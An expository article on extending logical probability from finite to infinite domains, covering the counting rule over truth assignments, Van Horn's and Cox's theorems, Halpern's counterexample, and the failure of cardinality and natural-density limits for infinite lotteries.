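# Extending logical probability from finite to infinite domains

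## How does counting truth assignments give a probability in a finite problem?

Logical probability is probability understood as a relation between two statements, a premise and a query, that logic alone determines. Deductive logic covers the extreme cases, in which the premise guarantees the query or rules it out, and a theory of logical probability supplies the degrees in between. One version of the view, which belongs to the Bayesian tradition of treating probability as a measure of reasonable belief, defines the degree as the number of possible situations in which both the premise and the query are true, divided by the number in which the premise is true. This ratio makes sense as long as the number of situations is finite. But many uses of probability involve endless series of trials, quantities that can take any value in an interval, or laws about every member of an unlimited population,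 and there the ratio can become infinity divided by infinity. Philosophers and mathematicians have proposed several ways to extend logical probability to such problems, and they disagree about which of the finite rules should still hold.

### Truth assignments and the counting rule

A propositional symbol, such as p or q, stands for a statement that is either true or false and is not broken down further. Formulas combine symbols with "not", "and", "or", "if ... then" and "if and only if". A truth assignment is a choice of true or false for every propositional symbol of a language, so a language with n symbols has 2^n truth assignments. The assignment also determines whether each formula is true. For example, "p and q" is true when both symbols are true, and "not p" is true when p is false. An assignment satisfies a formula if it makes the formula true, and a formula is satisfiable if at least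 one assignment satisfies it. Each truth assignment describes a possible world as completely as the language allows.

The premise, X, states everything known about the problem. The query, A, is the statement whose probability given X one wants to find. The counting rule then reads

P(A | X) = #(A and X) / #(X),

where #(...) is the number of truth assignments that satisfy the formula in the brackets. X has to be satisfiable, since otherwise the denominator is zero.

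Let X be "p or q", with "or" taken to include the case where both are true, and let A be "p".

| p | q | Premise "p or q" | Query "p" |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true |
| true | false | true | true |
| false | true | true | false |
| false | false | false | false |

Three assignments satisfy the premise and two of those satisfy the query, so the probability is 2/3. Now suppose the language has a third symbol, r, which occurs in neither formula. Every row of the table splits into two, one with r true and one with r false. Six assignments now satisfy the premise and four of those satisfy the query, so the probability is still 2/3. In general, k unused symbols multiply both the numerator and the denominator by 2^k, which cancels. It is therefore enough to count assignments to the symbols that occur in the premise or the query.

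A die roll can be represented by six symbols, one for each face, and a premise that exactly one of them is true. Without the premise, the symbols would be six unrelated statements with 64 possible truth assignments. Only six of those assignments satisfy the premise, so each face has probability 1/6. If we add to the premise that the outcome is odd, three assignments remain. "The outcome is 1 or 2" is true in one of them, so its probability is 1/3.

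### From equally possible cases to extended logic

Counting cases is the oldest way of assigning probabilities. *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability* (Terenin and Draper, 2015) begins its history of the subject in 1654, with letters in which Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat worked out a notion of probability based on equally possible outcomes. Pierre-Simon Laplace, in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, illustrated it with two throws of a coin. Three of the four equally possible cases contain at least one head, so the probability of at least one head is 3/4. Laplace added that when the cases are not equally possible, one must first determine their respective possibilities, and he called this one of the most delicate points of the theory. It is also the weak point of the definition, which is circular if "equally possible" just means "equally probable".

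*The Principles of Probability* (Swanson, 2025) traces the idea that reasoning under uncertainty needs its own logic to Leibniz in the seventeenth century, and attempts to build such a logic out of probability back at least to George Boole in 1854. The modern form of the project comes from two American physicists. In 1946 Richard Cox published an article that stated axioms for probability and derived its rules from them by Boolean algebra, as he recalls in *The Algebra of Probable Inference* (Cox, 1961). Jaynes (2003) built a treatment of statistics on that result in *Probability Theory*, under the motto "probability theory as extended logic". Jaynes held that the rules of probability apply to frequencies in repeated trials, but are also the only consistent rules for plausible reasoning of any kind, such as a policeman's inference from a broken shop window and a masked man with a bag of jewels.

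Cox's axioms determine how to calculate one probability from others, but not the starting values. *Axioms for the Measure of Evidence* (2025) criticizes the standard axioms, set out by the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov in 1933, for the same omission. Laplace's definition supplied starting values but relied on an unexplained notion of equal possibility. In *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning* (2017), the computer scientist Kevin Van Horn set out to derive these values from logic.

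### Van Horn's uniqueness theorem

Van Horn starts with a function that assigns a "plausibility" to every pair of a query and a satisfiable premise. Plausibilities need not be numbers at this stage, and some pairs of them may even be incomparable. The function may depend on the query and the premise and on nothing else, like a computer program that receives two strings of symbols and has no other source of information. It has to meet four requirements:

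1. Replacing the premise with a logically equivalent formula, or the query with one that is equivalent to it given the premise, leaves the plausibility unchanged.
2. Defining a new symbol changes nothing. If s is a symbol not used so far, one may add "s if and only if E" to the premise, for any formula E that does not contain s, without affecting a query that does not mention s.
3. Irrelevant information changes nothing. One may add to the premise any satisfiable formula that shares no symbol with the premise or the query.
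4. The order of implication is strict. If the premise implies "if A then B" but does not imply "if B then A", then A is strictly less plausible than B.

Each requirement has a counterpart in ordinary deduction. A premise's consequences do not change when somebody rewrites it in equivalent words, introduces an abbreviation, or mentions an unrelated fact. The fourth requirement preserves a ranking already present in deductive logic, since B is true in every possible world where A is true and in at least one more.

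Van Horn proves from these four conditions that plausibilities correspond one to one, and in the same order, to the rational numbers from 0 to 1, and that the number for A given X is the counting ratio. The opening example shows how the proof works. Three assignments satisfy "p or q", and we introduce a new symbol for each: t1 for "p and q", t2 for "p and not q", and t3 for "q and not p". By the second requirement, adding these definitions to the premise doesn't change the plausibility of p. Given the enlarged premise, p is equivalent to "t1 or t2", so by the first requirement we can replace the query p with "t1 or t2". The enlarged premise is equivalent to saying that exactly one of t1, t2 and t3 is true, that p holds if and only if t1 or t2 does, and that q holds if and only if t1 or t3 does. The last two clauses now define p and q, so we can drop them by applying the second requirement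 in reverse. The plausibility of p given "p or q" therefore equals the plausibility of "t1 or t2" given that exactly one of t1, t2 and t3 is true.

The same rewriting works for any premise with n satisfying assignments, m of which satisfy the query, so the plausibility can depend only on m and n. The satisfying assignments count equally because, once the rewriting has removed the original symbols and their meanings, nothing in the premise distinguishes one from another.

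The other two requirements complete the argument. Adding an irrelevant premise of the form "exactly one of these k new symbols is true" multiplies both counts by k, so 2 cases out of 3 must be as plausible as 4 out of 6 or 6 out of 9, and only the ratio m/n can matter. (Unused symbols on their own would give only factors of 2.) Any two different ratios can be written over a common denominator n. "One of the first m alternatives" implies "one of the first m + 1" but not the reverse, so by the fourth requirement a larger ratio means a strictly greater plausibility. Without that requirement, a three-valued scheme ("certainly true", "certainly false" and "undetermined") would meet the other three. Van Horn also checks that the counting rule meets all four requirements, which shows that they are consistent.

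The fourth requirement is that every truth assignment the premise leaves open must have a positive probability. In the discussion below *Bayesian probability theory as extended logic*, the blog post in which Van Horn announced the theorem, one reader called this a pretty strong assumption. The reply was that plausibilities describe a state of information, and that someone whose information doesn't rule out a possible world has no basis for being completely certain that it isn't the actual one. That seems right in a finite problem, and the requirement is easy to meet there because every assignment can be given a positive probability.

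A more serious limit is that the theorem assumes all the relevant information can be expressed as a formula and included in the premise. Van Horn raises the possibility that background knowledge includes "soft" relationships, which are only tendencies of some statements to go together, but leaves the question unresolved.

An old objection to equal weights shows why that condition matters. Van Horn (2003), in *Constructing a logic of plausible inference*, an earlier guide to Cox's work, takes it from Glenn Shafer, who developed a rival theory of belief. The example is whether there is life around the star Sirius. Equal weights give life a probability of 1/2 if the possibilities are life and no life, but 1/3 if they are life, planets without life, and no planets, although the person asking is supposed to be equally ignorant both times. However, the two lists represent different information,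 because the second includes the fact that life needs planets. With the single symbol "life", the counting rule gives 1/2. Adding the symbol "planets" without any link between the two gives two cases out of four, which is still 1/2. Adding the premise "if there is life, there are planets" removes one of the four assignments and leaves one favourable case out of three. The rule is therefore consistent, but it gives the question about Sirius a probability only when combined with a fully explicit premise.

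### Where unequal probabilities come from

Although every truth assignment that satisfies the premise counts equally, the alternatives of interest can have unequal probabilities, because one alternative may hold in more of those assignments than another. The theory can therefore handle more than fair dice and fair coins.

Van Horn illustrates this with Joseph Bertrand's box paradox. Three boxes that look the same from outside stand in a row, each with two drawers. One box has a gold coin in each drawer, one has a silver coin in each, and the third has one coin of each kind. You open the first drawer of the second box and find gold. Listing the possible contents of all six drawers and counting the cases that fit this observation gives a probability of 2/3 that the box's other drawer also holds gold. Someone who considers only whether the second box is the all-gold one or the mixed one will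 say 1/2.

| Second box | Ways to fill the other two boxes | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Gold, gold | The silver box and the mixed box, in either order, with the mixed box either way round | 4 |
| Gold, silver | The gold box and the silver box, in either order | 2 |

Four of the six cases are favourable, so the probability is 2/3, which agrees with Bayes' rule. The premise links the symbols for the other boxes to the old symbols, so one row splits into four and the other into two, whereas the idle symbol r split every row of the first table into the same number of parts. On this account, Laplace's proviso that nothing favours one case over another means that no further information is available that would multiply the cases unevenly.

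The same method produces any rational probability. To give an event probability 3/10, we can introduce ten new symbols and add to the premise that exactly one of them is true, and that the event occurs if and only if the true one is among the first three.

Counting truth assignments can also represent learning from experience. In the smallest interesting case of a general construction by Van Horn, an urn holds two numbered balls, and either none, only the first, or both are red. Somebody draws a ball, puts it back and draws again. The premise says that exactly one of the three hypotheses is true, that each draw picks exactly one ball, and how the colour of each draw depends on the hypothesis and the ball. There are 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 satisfying assignments. The first draw is red in six of them, so its probability is 1/2. Both draws are red in five, so the probability that the second is red, given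 that the first was, rises to 5/6. Without the symbols for the hypotheses and the balls, the two draws would be unrelated statements and the probability would stay at 1/2. Rudolf Carnap had rejected equal weights on truth assignments for that reason, and his confirmation functions build learning into the probability function itself, whereas in Van Horn's scheme the premise has to supply the connection between past and future draws.

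### Cox's theorem and the density assumption

Cox derived the laws of probability differently, and the difference matters for extending them to infinite domains because his proof seems to need an infinite domain from the outset. In the version in Van Horn's 2003 guide, plausibilities are real numbers, and logically equivalent statements have equal plausibility. The plausibility of "not A" is a function of the plausibility of A. The plausibility of "A and B" is a continuous, strictly increasing function F of the plausibility of A given B and the plausibility of B. By Cox's theorem, any such system can be rescaled into probability theory, so that F becomes multiplication and the values of A and "not A" add up to 1.

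The core of the proof is a remark about brackets. "A and (B and C)" says the same as "(A and B) and C", so computing its plausibility in two ways must give one result, and F has to satisfy

F(x, F(y, z)) = F(F(x, y), z).

If this equation holds for all values of x, y and z, then F must be multiplication on some scale. But the remark about brackets establishes the equation only for triples of values that some chain of propositions takes. To extend it to all triples, the proof needs a density assumption: for any three numbers between 0 and 1, there are propositions whose successive conditional plausibilities come as close to those numbers as one likes. A finite domain has finitely many propositions, so a fixed plausibility function takes only finitely many values, with gaps between them. The assumption therefore fails for Terenin and Draper's example of a pair of dice. *The universal logic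 of repeated experiments* (2026) points out that it fails even for a single coin toss.

*A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine* (Halpern 2011, first published in a journal in 1999) showed that the gap is in the theorem, not just in the proof. The counterexample has a domain of twelve points with carefully chosen weights. Belief in one event given another is the ordinary ratio of weights, except that whenever the condition includes the last three points, a minute amount δ moves from one of those points to another. The resulting beliefs fit a smooth, steadily increasing function F, and belief in "not A" is 1 minus belief in A. But when F combines the values 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19, whose ordinary product is 3/19, the result is 3/19 with the brackets placed one way and (3 − δ)/19 with them placed the other way, so no rescaling can turn such a system into probability theory. The conflict never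 shows up within the domain, because twelve points are too few to contain a chain of events that takes these three values in succession.

Halpern concluded that Cox's argument for probability is weaker than its admirers believed, not that anyone should give up probability. In a follow-up note, *Cox's Theorem Revisited* (1999), Halpern concedes that Cox recognized that the equation had to hold everywhere and simply assumed that it did, which Halpern thinks makes matters worse. Halpern also lists two repairs. One is to embed the finite domain in an infinite one, for instance by adding endless tosses of a fair coin. The other is to require a single notion of belief, with the same F, for a whole family of domains. Each domain may be finite, but the family must contain infinitely many of them. Halpern finds neither assumption obviously natural, since many problems in artificial intelligence concern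 one finite domain, and both repairs exclude a notion of belief with only finitely many degrees.

Van Horn first replied in 2003 that a logic of plausible reasoning that fit only one domain would have little value, just as mathematics would have had little value if every new field had required new rules of deduction. Even within one finite domain, the information can vary without limit. Suppose all you know about a point is that it lies on the perimeter of a right-angled triangle of given width and height. The plausibility that it lies on the vertical side should change smoothly as the triangle gets taller, though the proposition stays the same. In 2017 Van Horn argued more bluntly that the counterexample relies on a separate plausibility function for every domain, whereas there is only one relation of logical consequence and there should be only one plausibility function extending it.

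Halpern and Van Horn agree on the mathematics. Halpern's result for families of domains is close to what Van Horn asks for, and Halpern grants that it seems to fit what Cox and Jaynes had in mind. They disagree about whether someone with a single finite problem has to consider other problems at all. The 2017 theorem does not settle this. It needs no density assumption and no function F, which is an improvement, but its second and third requirements rely on an unlimited supply of new symbols, and its fourth makes the set of plausibilities infinite. Someone who insists on one closed domain and a few degrees of belief can reject those requirements too. Van Horn answers that banning new symbols would be artificial, since ordinary logic already permits them.

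### Additivity, partitions and the kinds of infinity

An event is a set of possible situations, such as the set of truth assignments that satisfy a given statement. Two events are mutually exclusive if no situation belongs to both. Finite additivity is the principle that the probability of a union of finitely many mutually exclusive events is the sum of their probabilities. The counting rule satisfies this principle because the number of cases in several non-overlapping groups is the sum of the numbers in each. Countable additivity extends the principle to a countably infinite list of mutually exclusive events, which is a list that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. A probability function that is finitely additive but not countably additive is called merely finitely additive.

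Kolmogorov took countable additivity as an axiom. According to Terenin and Draper, Jaynes's version of Cox's theorem and Bruno de Finetti's betting argument for probability each yield all of Kolmogorov's axioms except that one. Terenin and Draper derive it by adding an axiom of continuity. No finite problem can decide between finite and countable additivity. With finitely many truth assignments, only finitely many events in any infinite list of mutually exclusive events can be non-empty, and the empty ones add nothing to the sum of the probabilities.

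A partition is a set of mutually exclusive events of which exactly one must occur, like the six faces of a die. Conditional probability is the probability of A once B has joined the premise. Under the counting rule it needs no separate definition, because P(A | B and X) is the same ratio with a stronger premise, and cancelling a common count gives the product rule

P(A and B | X) = P(B | X) × P(A | B and X).

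Textbooks usually define conditional probability differently, as P(A and B) divided by P(B), provided P(B) is not zero. In a finite problem the two approaches agree, because any B compatible with the premise is true in at least one truth assignment that satisfies the premise, and so has a positive probability.

A problem can be infinite in several ways. The language may have infinitely many symbols, which is harmless if each premise and query uses only finitely many of them, because the rest cancel. Van Horn's theorem assumes such a language and leaves problems that involve infinitely many symbols at once to be handled by taking limits. There may also be infinitely many individuals, so that "everything is F" covers more cases than any finite formula can list. Or a partition may have infinitely many cells, as when someone draws one ticket from a lottery with a ticket for every whole number.

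The set of premises may also be infinite. This causes no difficulty in deductive logic, because whatever follows from an infinite set of premises follows from some finite part of it. The same is not true of probabilities. If the premises are "q or p1", "q or p2", "q or p3" and so on, the probability of q is 2/3 given the first premise, 4/5 given the first two, 8/9 given the first three, and 2^n/(2^n + 1) given the first n. Even the whole set of premises does not imply q, but each new premise raises its probability, so no finite part can replace the whole set.

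## Why does counting fail when there are infinitely many truth assignments?

Suppose a language has infinitely many propositional symbols, s1, s2, s3 and so on. A truth assignment is then an endless sequence of trues and falses, and Georg Cantor's diagonal argument shows that no numbered list can contain all of these sequences. Given any such list, we can build a new assignment that gives s1 the opposite of its value in the first assignment, s2 the opposite of its value in the second, and so on. The new assignment differs from every assignment on the list in at least one place, so the list is incomplete. Mathematicians call a set uncountable if no numbered list can contain all its members.

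With n symbols there are 2^n assignments and 2^(2^n) sets of assignments, and each set has a formula that is true in exactly its members. *AGM Belief Revision, Semantically* (2021), a study of how to revise beliefs, points out that this correspondence fails when there are infinitely many symbols. Formulas are finite strings of symbols, so a numbered list can contain all of them, but no such list can contain all the sets of assignments. Most sets therefore have no formula.

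### Why the size of an infinite set gives no ratio

By the standard definition, two infinite sets have the same cardinality, or size, if their members can be paired off with none left over in either set. Changing the value of s1 pairs each assignment that satisfies "s1" with one that satisfies "not s1", so those two sets are equally large, as they should be. But the sets of assignments that satisfy "s1" and "s1 and s2" are also equally large. An assignment that satisfies "s1" becomes one that satisfies "s1 and s2" if we insert an extra "true" in second place and move the later values along by one. Every assignment that satisfies "s1 and s2" arises in this way from exactly one that satisfies "s1".

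In a language with two symbols, the counting rule gives these three statements the probabilities 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4. With infinitely many symbols, cardinality cannot reproduce those numbers, because the set of assignments satisfying each statement is as large as the set of all assignments. The same is true of every satisfiable formula. Once its own symbols have values that satisfy it, infinitely many others remain free, and these can be assigned values in as many ways as all the symbols in the language can. Cardinality therefore distinguishes only impossible, certain and intermediate statements, which is the three-valued scheme that Van Horn's requirement of a strict order was meant to exclude.

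### The ratios that survive

The earlier ratio still works for any two finite formulas, because Van Horn counts assignments only to the symbols that occur in them, and the number of such assignments is finite however large the language is. *Almost-Uniform Bayesian Convergence to the Truth Is Not Characterized by Countable Additivity* (2026) uses the term "finite information" for the corresponding sets of infinite sequences, because a finite initial segment of a sequence determines whether it belongs to the set.

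The rule that remains is still quite limited. Ratios of finite counts are always rational numbers, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) observes that Laplace's definition, read as a rule about finitely many cases, therefore rules out irrational probabilities such as 1/√2, along with theories that use them, such as quantum mechanics. The rule also gives no value to a statement that has no finite equivalent.

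### Statements with no finite equivalent

Whether a formula is true depends only on the values of the symbols it contains, and every formula contains finitely many symbols. So no formula is equivalent to a statement whose truth depends on symbols arbitrarily far down the list.

The simplest case is an infinite set of premises that is not equivalent to any single formula. *AGM Belief Revision, Semantically* gives the example of p2, p4, p6 and so on, all asserted together. If a formula were equivalent to this set, it would be true when every symbol is true. It would stay true if an even-numbered symbol that it does not contain were made false, but one of the premises would then be false. The same argument applies to the premises "q or p1", "q or p2", "q or p3" and so on, starting with q false and every p true and then making false a p that the formula does not contain.

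The query "every s_i is true" fails for a similar reason. Exactly one assignment satisfies it, but any satisfiable formula has infinitely many satisfying assignments. The query implies the conjunction "s1 and s2 and ... and sn" for every n, but none of these conjunctions implies the query.

Statements about "everything" cause no such trouble in a finite domain. Van Horn shows how to translate Carnap's languages for N named individuals into propositional logic, replacing "everything is F" with "a1 is F and a2 is F and ... and aN is F". The translation works only if every individual has a name and the list of names is finite. Each individual needs its own clause, so no finite conjunction can cover an infinite domain.

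*Why Not Extend Predicate Logic?*, an essay defending Jaynes's approach, treats this as the fundamental difference between propositional logic and first-order predicate logic, the logic of "for all" and "there exists". It argues that propositional logic is enough for queries about what may happen, because people make finitely many observations of limited precision and never observe that a universal statement is true. It grants that the premise may need infinitely many propositions to express everything someone knows. The argument is persuasive for predictions, but people also ask how probable a law of nature is, and a law is a universal statement.

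Swanson uses a richer language, in which a conjunction of countably many formulas is itself a formula, so "every s_i is true" can be written as a sentence. Counting still doesn't give a ratio, because that sentence is true under only one of infinitely many assignments.

*Equilibria und weiteres Heiteres II* (2011), a collection of notes on logic, gives an infinite list of mutually exclusive alternatives in which the i-th is that p_i is the first true symbol. The list begins "p1", "p2 and not p1", "p3 and neither p1 nor p2". Each alternative is a finite formula, and counting gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The statement that one of them holds has no finite equivalent, because it is false only in the assignment where every symbol is false, and a finite formula that is false in one assignment is false in infinitely many. Finite additivity gives the first n alternatives a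 total probability of 1 − 1/2^n but doesn't cover the whole list. The finite values are still enough in this example, because the probability that none of the alternatives holds is at most 1/2^n for every n, so it must be 0 if it is a real number.

The premise that exactly one of s1, s2, s3 and so on is true describes an infinite lottery. An infinite set of finite formulas, one for each pair of symbols, can express the requirement that no two symbols are true together. But no set of finite formulas, even an infinite one, can express the requirement that at least one symbol is true. Suppose a formula is true whenever exactly one symbol is true. Some symbol does not appear in it, and the assignment that makes only that symbol true agrees with the all-false assignment on every symbol in the formula. The formula is therefore true in the all-false assignment as well. So any set of finite formulas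 that rules out a lottery with no winner also rules out at least one ticket as the sole winner.

### When the ratio becomes 0/0

Shares of assignments can replace counts for a formula that contains only symbols from s1 to sn, because it has a definite share of the 2^n assignments to those symbols. For example, "s1 and s2" has a share of 1/4 even in an infinite language. Shares fail for the premise "exactly one s_i is true". Infinitely many assignments satisfy it, one for each symbol. But only n + 1 of the 2^n ways to fill in the first n values are compatible with it, so its share approaches 0 as n grows: either one of the n symbols is true, or none of them is and the true one comes later.

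| Symbols considered | Compatible assignments | All assignments | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 75% |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | 19% |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 | 1.1% |
| 20 | 21 | 1,048,576 | 0.002% |

The share of assignments that satisfy the premise can't exceed any figure in the last column, however far the table continues, so it is 0. The share that satisfy both the premise and "s1" is also 0, so the probability of "s1" given the premise is 0/0, which is undefined.

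Definitions can cause the same problem as lotteries. Adding a definition of the form "s if and only if E" to a premise halves the premise's share of the truth assignments. In a finite problem the halving cancels because it affects the numerator and denominator equally, but infinitely many definitions reduce both to zero. Van Horn ran into this problem in a model of repeated trials with an unknown success rate. The premise determines each trial's outcome from the success rate and a random number, which halves its share once per trial, so the share after I trials is 1/2^I. Van Horn therefore kept the number of trials finite and acknowledged that the treatment of infinite domains was incomplete.

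A correct probability may exist even when the ratio is 0/0. Suppose the premise is that s2, s4, s6 and so on are all true, and the query is "s1". The share of truth assignments that satisfy the premise is zero, and so is the share that satisfy both the premise and the query. But the premise and the query have no symbols in common, so the principle that irrelevant information changes nothing suggests the answer 1/2. In *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, Hájek (2003) argues that conditional probabilities can be well defined when the condition has probability zero. He concludes that conditional probability should be the basic notion, and that the ratio should only constrain it where the ratio exists.

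That proposal suits logical probability, which takes a premise and a query from the start, but it leaves open how to find the values. Irrelevance doesn't help when the premise is "exactly one s_i is true", since every symbol occurs in it. Logic gives "s1 and s2" a probability of 0 under this premise, and the premise's symmetry suggests that s1 and s2 should be equally probable, but neither determines their probability.

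### Why some possibilities must have probability zero

Van Horn's requirement of a strict order implies that whatever the premise leaves possible has a positive probability. With equal weights, infinite problems violate this requirement. The premises "q or p1", "q or p2" and so on are again an example. Every assignment that makes q true satisfies them all, and those assignments have a share of 1/2. If q is false, every p has to be true, and the share of such assignments is 0. The ratio therefore gives q a probability of 1, the same as a certainty, although the premises do not imply q.

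Unequal weights can give the neglected assignment a small positive probability, but they cannot do this for every assignment. If n mutually exclusive events each had a probability above 1/n, then by finite additivity their union would have a probability above 1, which is impossible. Truth assignments are mutually exclusive, so fewer than n of them can have a probability above 1/n. Every positive real number exceeds 1/n for some n, so we can list every assignment with positive probability by taking those above 1/2, then those above 1/3, and so on. Each step adds finitely many assignments, so the list is countable. There are uncountably many truth assignments, so all but countably many of them must have probability 0.

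Hájek proves a general version of this result for real-valued probabilities on any uncountable set. Terenin and Draper (2015), in *Rigorizing and Extending the Cox–Jaynes Derivation of Probability*, distinguish three leading positions in the wider dispute: allowing only finite sets, allowing infinite sets with finite additivity, and allowing infinite sets with countable additivity. The argument above uses only finite additivity, so avoiding the zeros requires keeping to finite sets, and giving up countable additivity is not enough.

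The strict order holds for finite formulas. A satisfiable formula with n symbols has a share of at least 1/2^n. *Equilibria und weiteres Heiteres II* proves that any collection of mutually exclusive satisfiable formulas is at most countable, so the argument about uncountably many events does not apply here.

Philosophers call a probability function regular if it gives 0 only to contradictions and 1 only to logical truths. According to Hájek, Carnap, Harold Jeffreys, Abner Shimony and others have proposed some version of regularity as a condition on rational belief, while de Finetti and Isaac Levi opposed it. One way to keep regularity is to allow infinitesimal probabilities, which are greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. Another is to keep real numbers and recover the missing distinctions by other means. Thong (2023) examines proposals by de Finetti, Hájek and Kenny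 Easwaran to rank events partly by conditional probabilities and by which events contain which others. These proposals rank possible events above impossible ones, but Thong gives a counterexample in which they wrongly order two exclusive events of equal positive probability.

### Which of the four requirements still hold

Logically equivalent statements can still have equal plausibility, because that requirement doesn't depend on their length. Irrelevant information can still leave a finite query and premise unaffected, even when it consists of infinitely many formulas, as in the example of the even-numbered symbols. Probability still preserves the order of implication in a weaker form. If A implies B, then A is at most as probable as B.

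The requirement about defining new symbols needs a restriction that is easy to overlook. It holds for one definition, and so for any finite number, but not for infinitely many at once. Let new symbols t1, t2, t3 and so on record the values of the old ones according to this scheme:

| Old assignment begins | New assignment begins | Remaining new values |
|---|---|---|
| s1 true | t1 true, t2 true | Copied from s2 onwards |
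| s1 false, s2 true | t1 true, t2 false | Copied from s3 onwards |
| s1 false, s2 false | t1 false | Copied from s3 onwards |

Each new symbol has a finite definition in terms of the old ones. For instance, t1 is true if and only if "s1 or s2" is. Every new assignment comes from exactly one old assignment, so one can also define the old symbols in terms of the new, and "s1" is equivalent to "t1 and t2". If it were legitimate to add all these definitions and then drop the old symbols, as Van Horn's proof does with finitely many, "s1" would have to be exactly as plausible as "t1 and t2". But counting s-assignments gives 1/2 for "s1", while counting t-assignments gives 1/4 for "t1 and t2". This conflict cannot arise in a finite problem, because a one-to-one recoding preserves the number of cases. With infinitely many symbols, treating the s-assignments equally is different from treating the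 t-assignments equally, and the logical equivalence of the two vocabularies gives no reason to prefer either.

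## Why do limits of finite ratios not settle the matter?

The limit of finite ratios may not exist, and when it does, its value can depend on choices that appear in neither the premise nor the query. Limits are a natural thing to try because counting works for a lottery with N tickets, however large N is, but fails for one with a ticket for every whole number. One can find the ratio for N tickets and take its limit as N grows. Similarly, one can replace a premise that no finite formula expresses with a sequence of finite premises that approach it, and take the limit of the resulting ratios.

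### Natural density and its four defects

Let A be a set of positive whole numbers. The natural density of A is

d(A) = the limit, as N grows, of (how many of the numbers 1 to N belong to A) / N,

provided that this limit exists. If the premise is that exactly one of s1 to sN is true, the counting rule gives "the winning number is in A" exactly this share. Natural density is therefore the value that the counting rule approaches when the lottery grows by one ticket at a time. The even numbers have density 1/2 and the multiples of 3 have density 1/3. The perfect squares have density 0, because they make up 10 of the first 100 numbers but only 1,000 of the first million. Every finite set also has density 0.

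First, the result depends on the order of the tickets. Suppose we list the numbers as 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6 and so on, taking the next two odd numbers and then the next even one. Every number still appears exactly once, but each group of three contains one even number, so the share of even numbers now approaches 1/3. If we took nine even numbers after each odd one, the limit would be 9/10. Jaynes concluded that the probability that an integer is even can have any value between 0 and 1, depending on the limiting process, and compared this to an infinite series whose sum changes when its terms are rearranged.

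The usual order of the numbers is sometimes part of the information. If the numbers label successive days, for instance, the order in which the cases arrive belongs in the premise. In a lottery, however, the numbers only name the tickets, so the premise "exactly one of s1, s2, s3 and so on is true" means the same thing in whatever order one writes the symbols.

Secondly, many sets have no density even in the usual order. The numbers whose first digit is 1 are a familiar example.

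| N | Numbers up to N that begin with 1 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 0.111 |
| 19 | 11 | 0.579 |
| 99 | 11 | 0.111 |
| 199 | 111 | 0.558 |
| 999 | 111 | 0.111 |
| 1,999 | 1,111 | 0.556 |

The share of numbers up to N that begin with 1 rises while N itself begins with 1 and falls otherwise. Each rising or falling stretch is about ten times as long as the last one of its kind, so the share keeps swinging between 1/9 and roughly 5/9.

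A third problem is that two sets can each have a density although their intersection has none. Divide the numbers into the pairs 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on. Let B contain one number from each pair, the even one if it begins with 1 and the odd one otherwise. B and the set of even numbers both have density 1/2. The numbers in both sets are the even numbers that begin with 1. Their share of the numbers up to n keeps swinging between about 1/18 and 5/18 as n grows, so they have no density. "The winner is even and in B" would then have no probability, although "the winner is even" and "the winner is in B" would each have one. The probability that the winner is in B, given that it is even, would also be undefined. This is hardly acceptable in a logic of probability, because "and" is one of the operations it is supposed to handle.

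Finally, natural density is not countably additive. Each single ticket has density 0, but all the tickets together have density 1. In a finite lottery with N tickets, each ticket has probability 1/N and the total is 1. As N grows, each ticket's probability approaches 0 while the total stays at 1, so the limits add up to 0 rather than 1. Kerkvliet and Meester (2014), in *Uniquely determined uniform probability on the natural numbers*, explain why this problem does not arise for a point chosen at random between 0 and 1. Each point has probability 0, and so does every countable set of points. But an interval contains uncountably many points, so countable additivity does not determine the interval's probability, whereas every set of whole numbers is countable. Bruno de Finetti, who proposed requiring only finite additivity, would not have called this fourth feature a defect. The other three are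 a problem for anyone who expects the premise to determine the answer.

### Two routes to the same premise

The lottery makes it look as if the trouble comes from numbering the tickets, but it also arises when the limit runs through ordinary finite formulas. Consider two series of premises, with n at least 2:

- X_n: "s2 to sn are all true".
- Y_n: "s1 is true and s2 to sn are all true, or s1 is false and s2 to s(n+1) are all true".

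The query is "s1". To compare the two premises, we count assignments to the symbols s1 through s(n+1). X_n fixes s2 through sn and leaves s1 and s(n+1) free, so four assignments satisfy it, and s1 is true in two of them. Y_n leaves s(n+1) free if s1 is true, which gives two assignments. If s1 is false, s(n+1) must be true, which gives one.

| Premise | Assignments with s1 true | Assignments with s1 false | Probability of s1 |
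|---|---|---|---|
| X_n | 2 | 2 | 1/2 |
| Y_n | 2 | 1 | 2/3 |

These figures are the same for every n, so the limits are 1/2 and 2/3. Yet both series converge to the same premise. An assignment that satisfies every X_n must make s2 and all later symbols true, but can make s1 either true or false. Exactly the same two assignments satisfy every Y_n.

We can combine the two series into one. Y_n implies X_n, and X_(n+1) implies Y_n, so the premises X_2, Y_2, X_3, Y_3 and so on become steadily stronger. The probability of s1 alternates between 1/2 and 2/3 along this series, so it has no limit.

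Other values are just as easy to obtain. If the premise requires two extra true symbols when s1 is false, the probability is 4/5, and if it requires them when s1 is true, the probability is 1/5. More generally, the premise can allow *a* patterns for the next few symbols when s1 is true and *b* patterns when it is false, with the all-true pattern included in both cases. The probability is then *a*/(*a* + *b*), which can be any fraction strictly between 0 and 1, and the limiting premise is still the same.

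Which series looks contrived depends on the vocabulary. In terms of the s symbols, X_n looks like the straightforward way to approach this premise and Y_n looks contrived. X_n also doesn't mention s1, so by Van Horn's requirement about irrelevant information it should leave the probability of s1 at 1/2. But we can define a second vocabulary in which the roles are reversed. Let t1 mean the same as s1. If s1 is true, let each of the other t symbols copy the s symbol with the same number. If s1 is false, let t2 be true when s2 and s3 are both true, and in that case let t3 copy s4, t4 copy s5 and so on. (If t2 is false, the next few symbols can record the values of s2 and s3, and the rest can copy what remains, so that no information is lost.) In this vocabulary Y_n is "t2 to tn are all true", which doesn't mention t1, and X_n is the formula that looks contrived. Counting t-assignments gives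 s1 a probability of 1/2 given Y_n, and 1/3 given X_n once n is at least 3.

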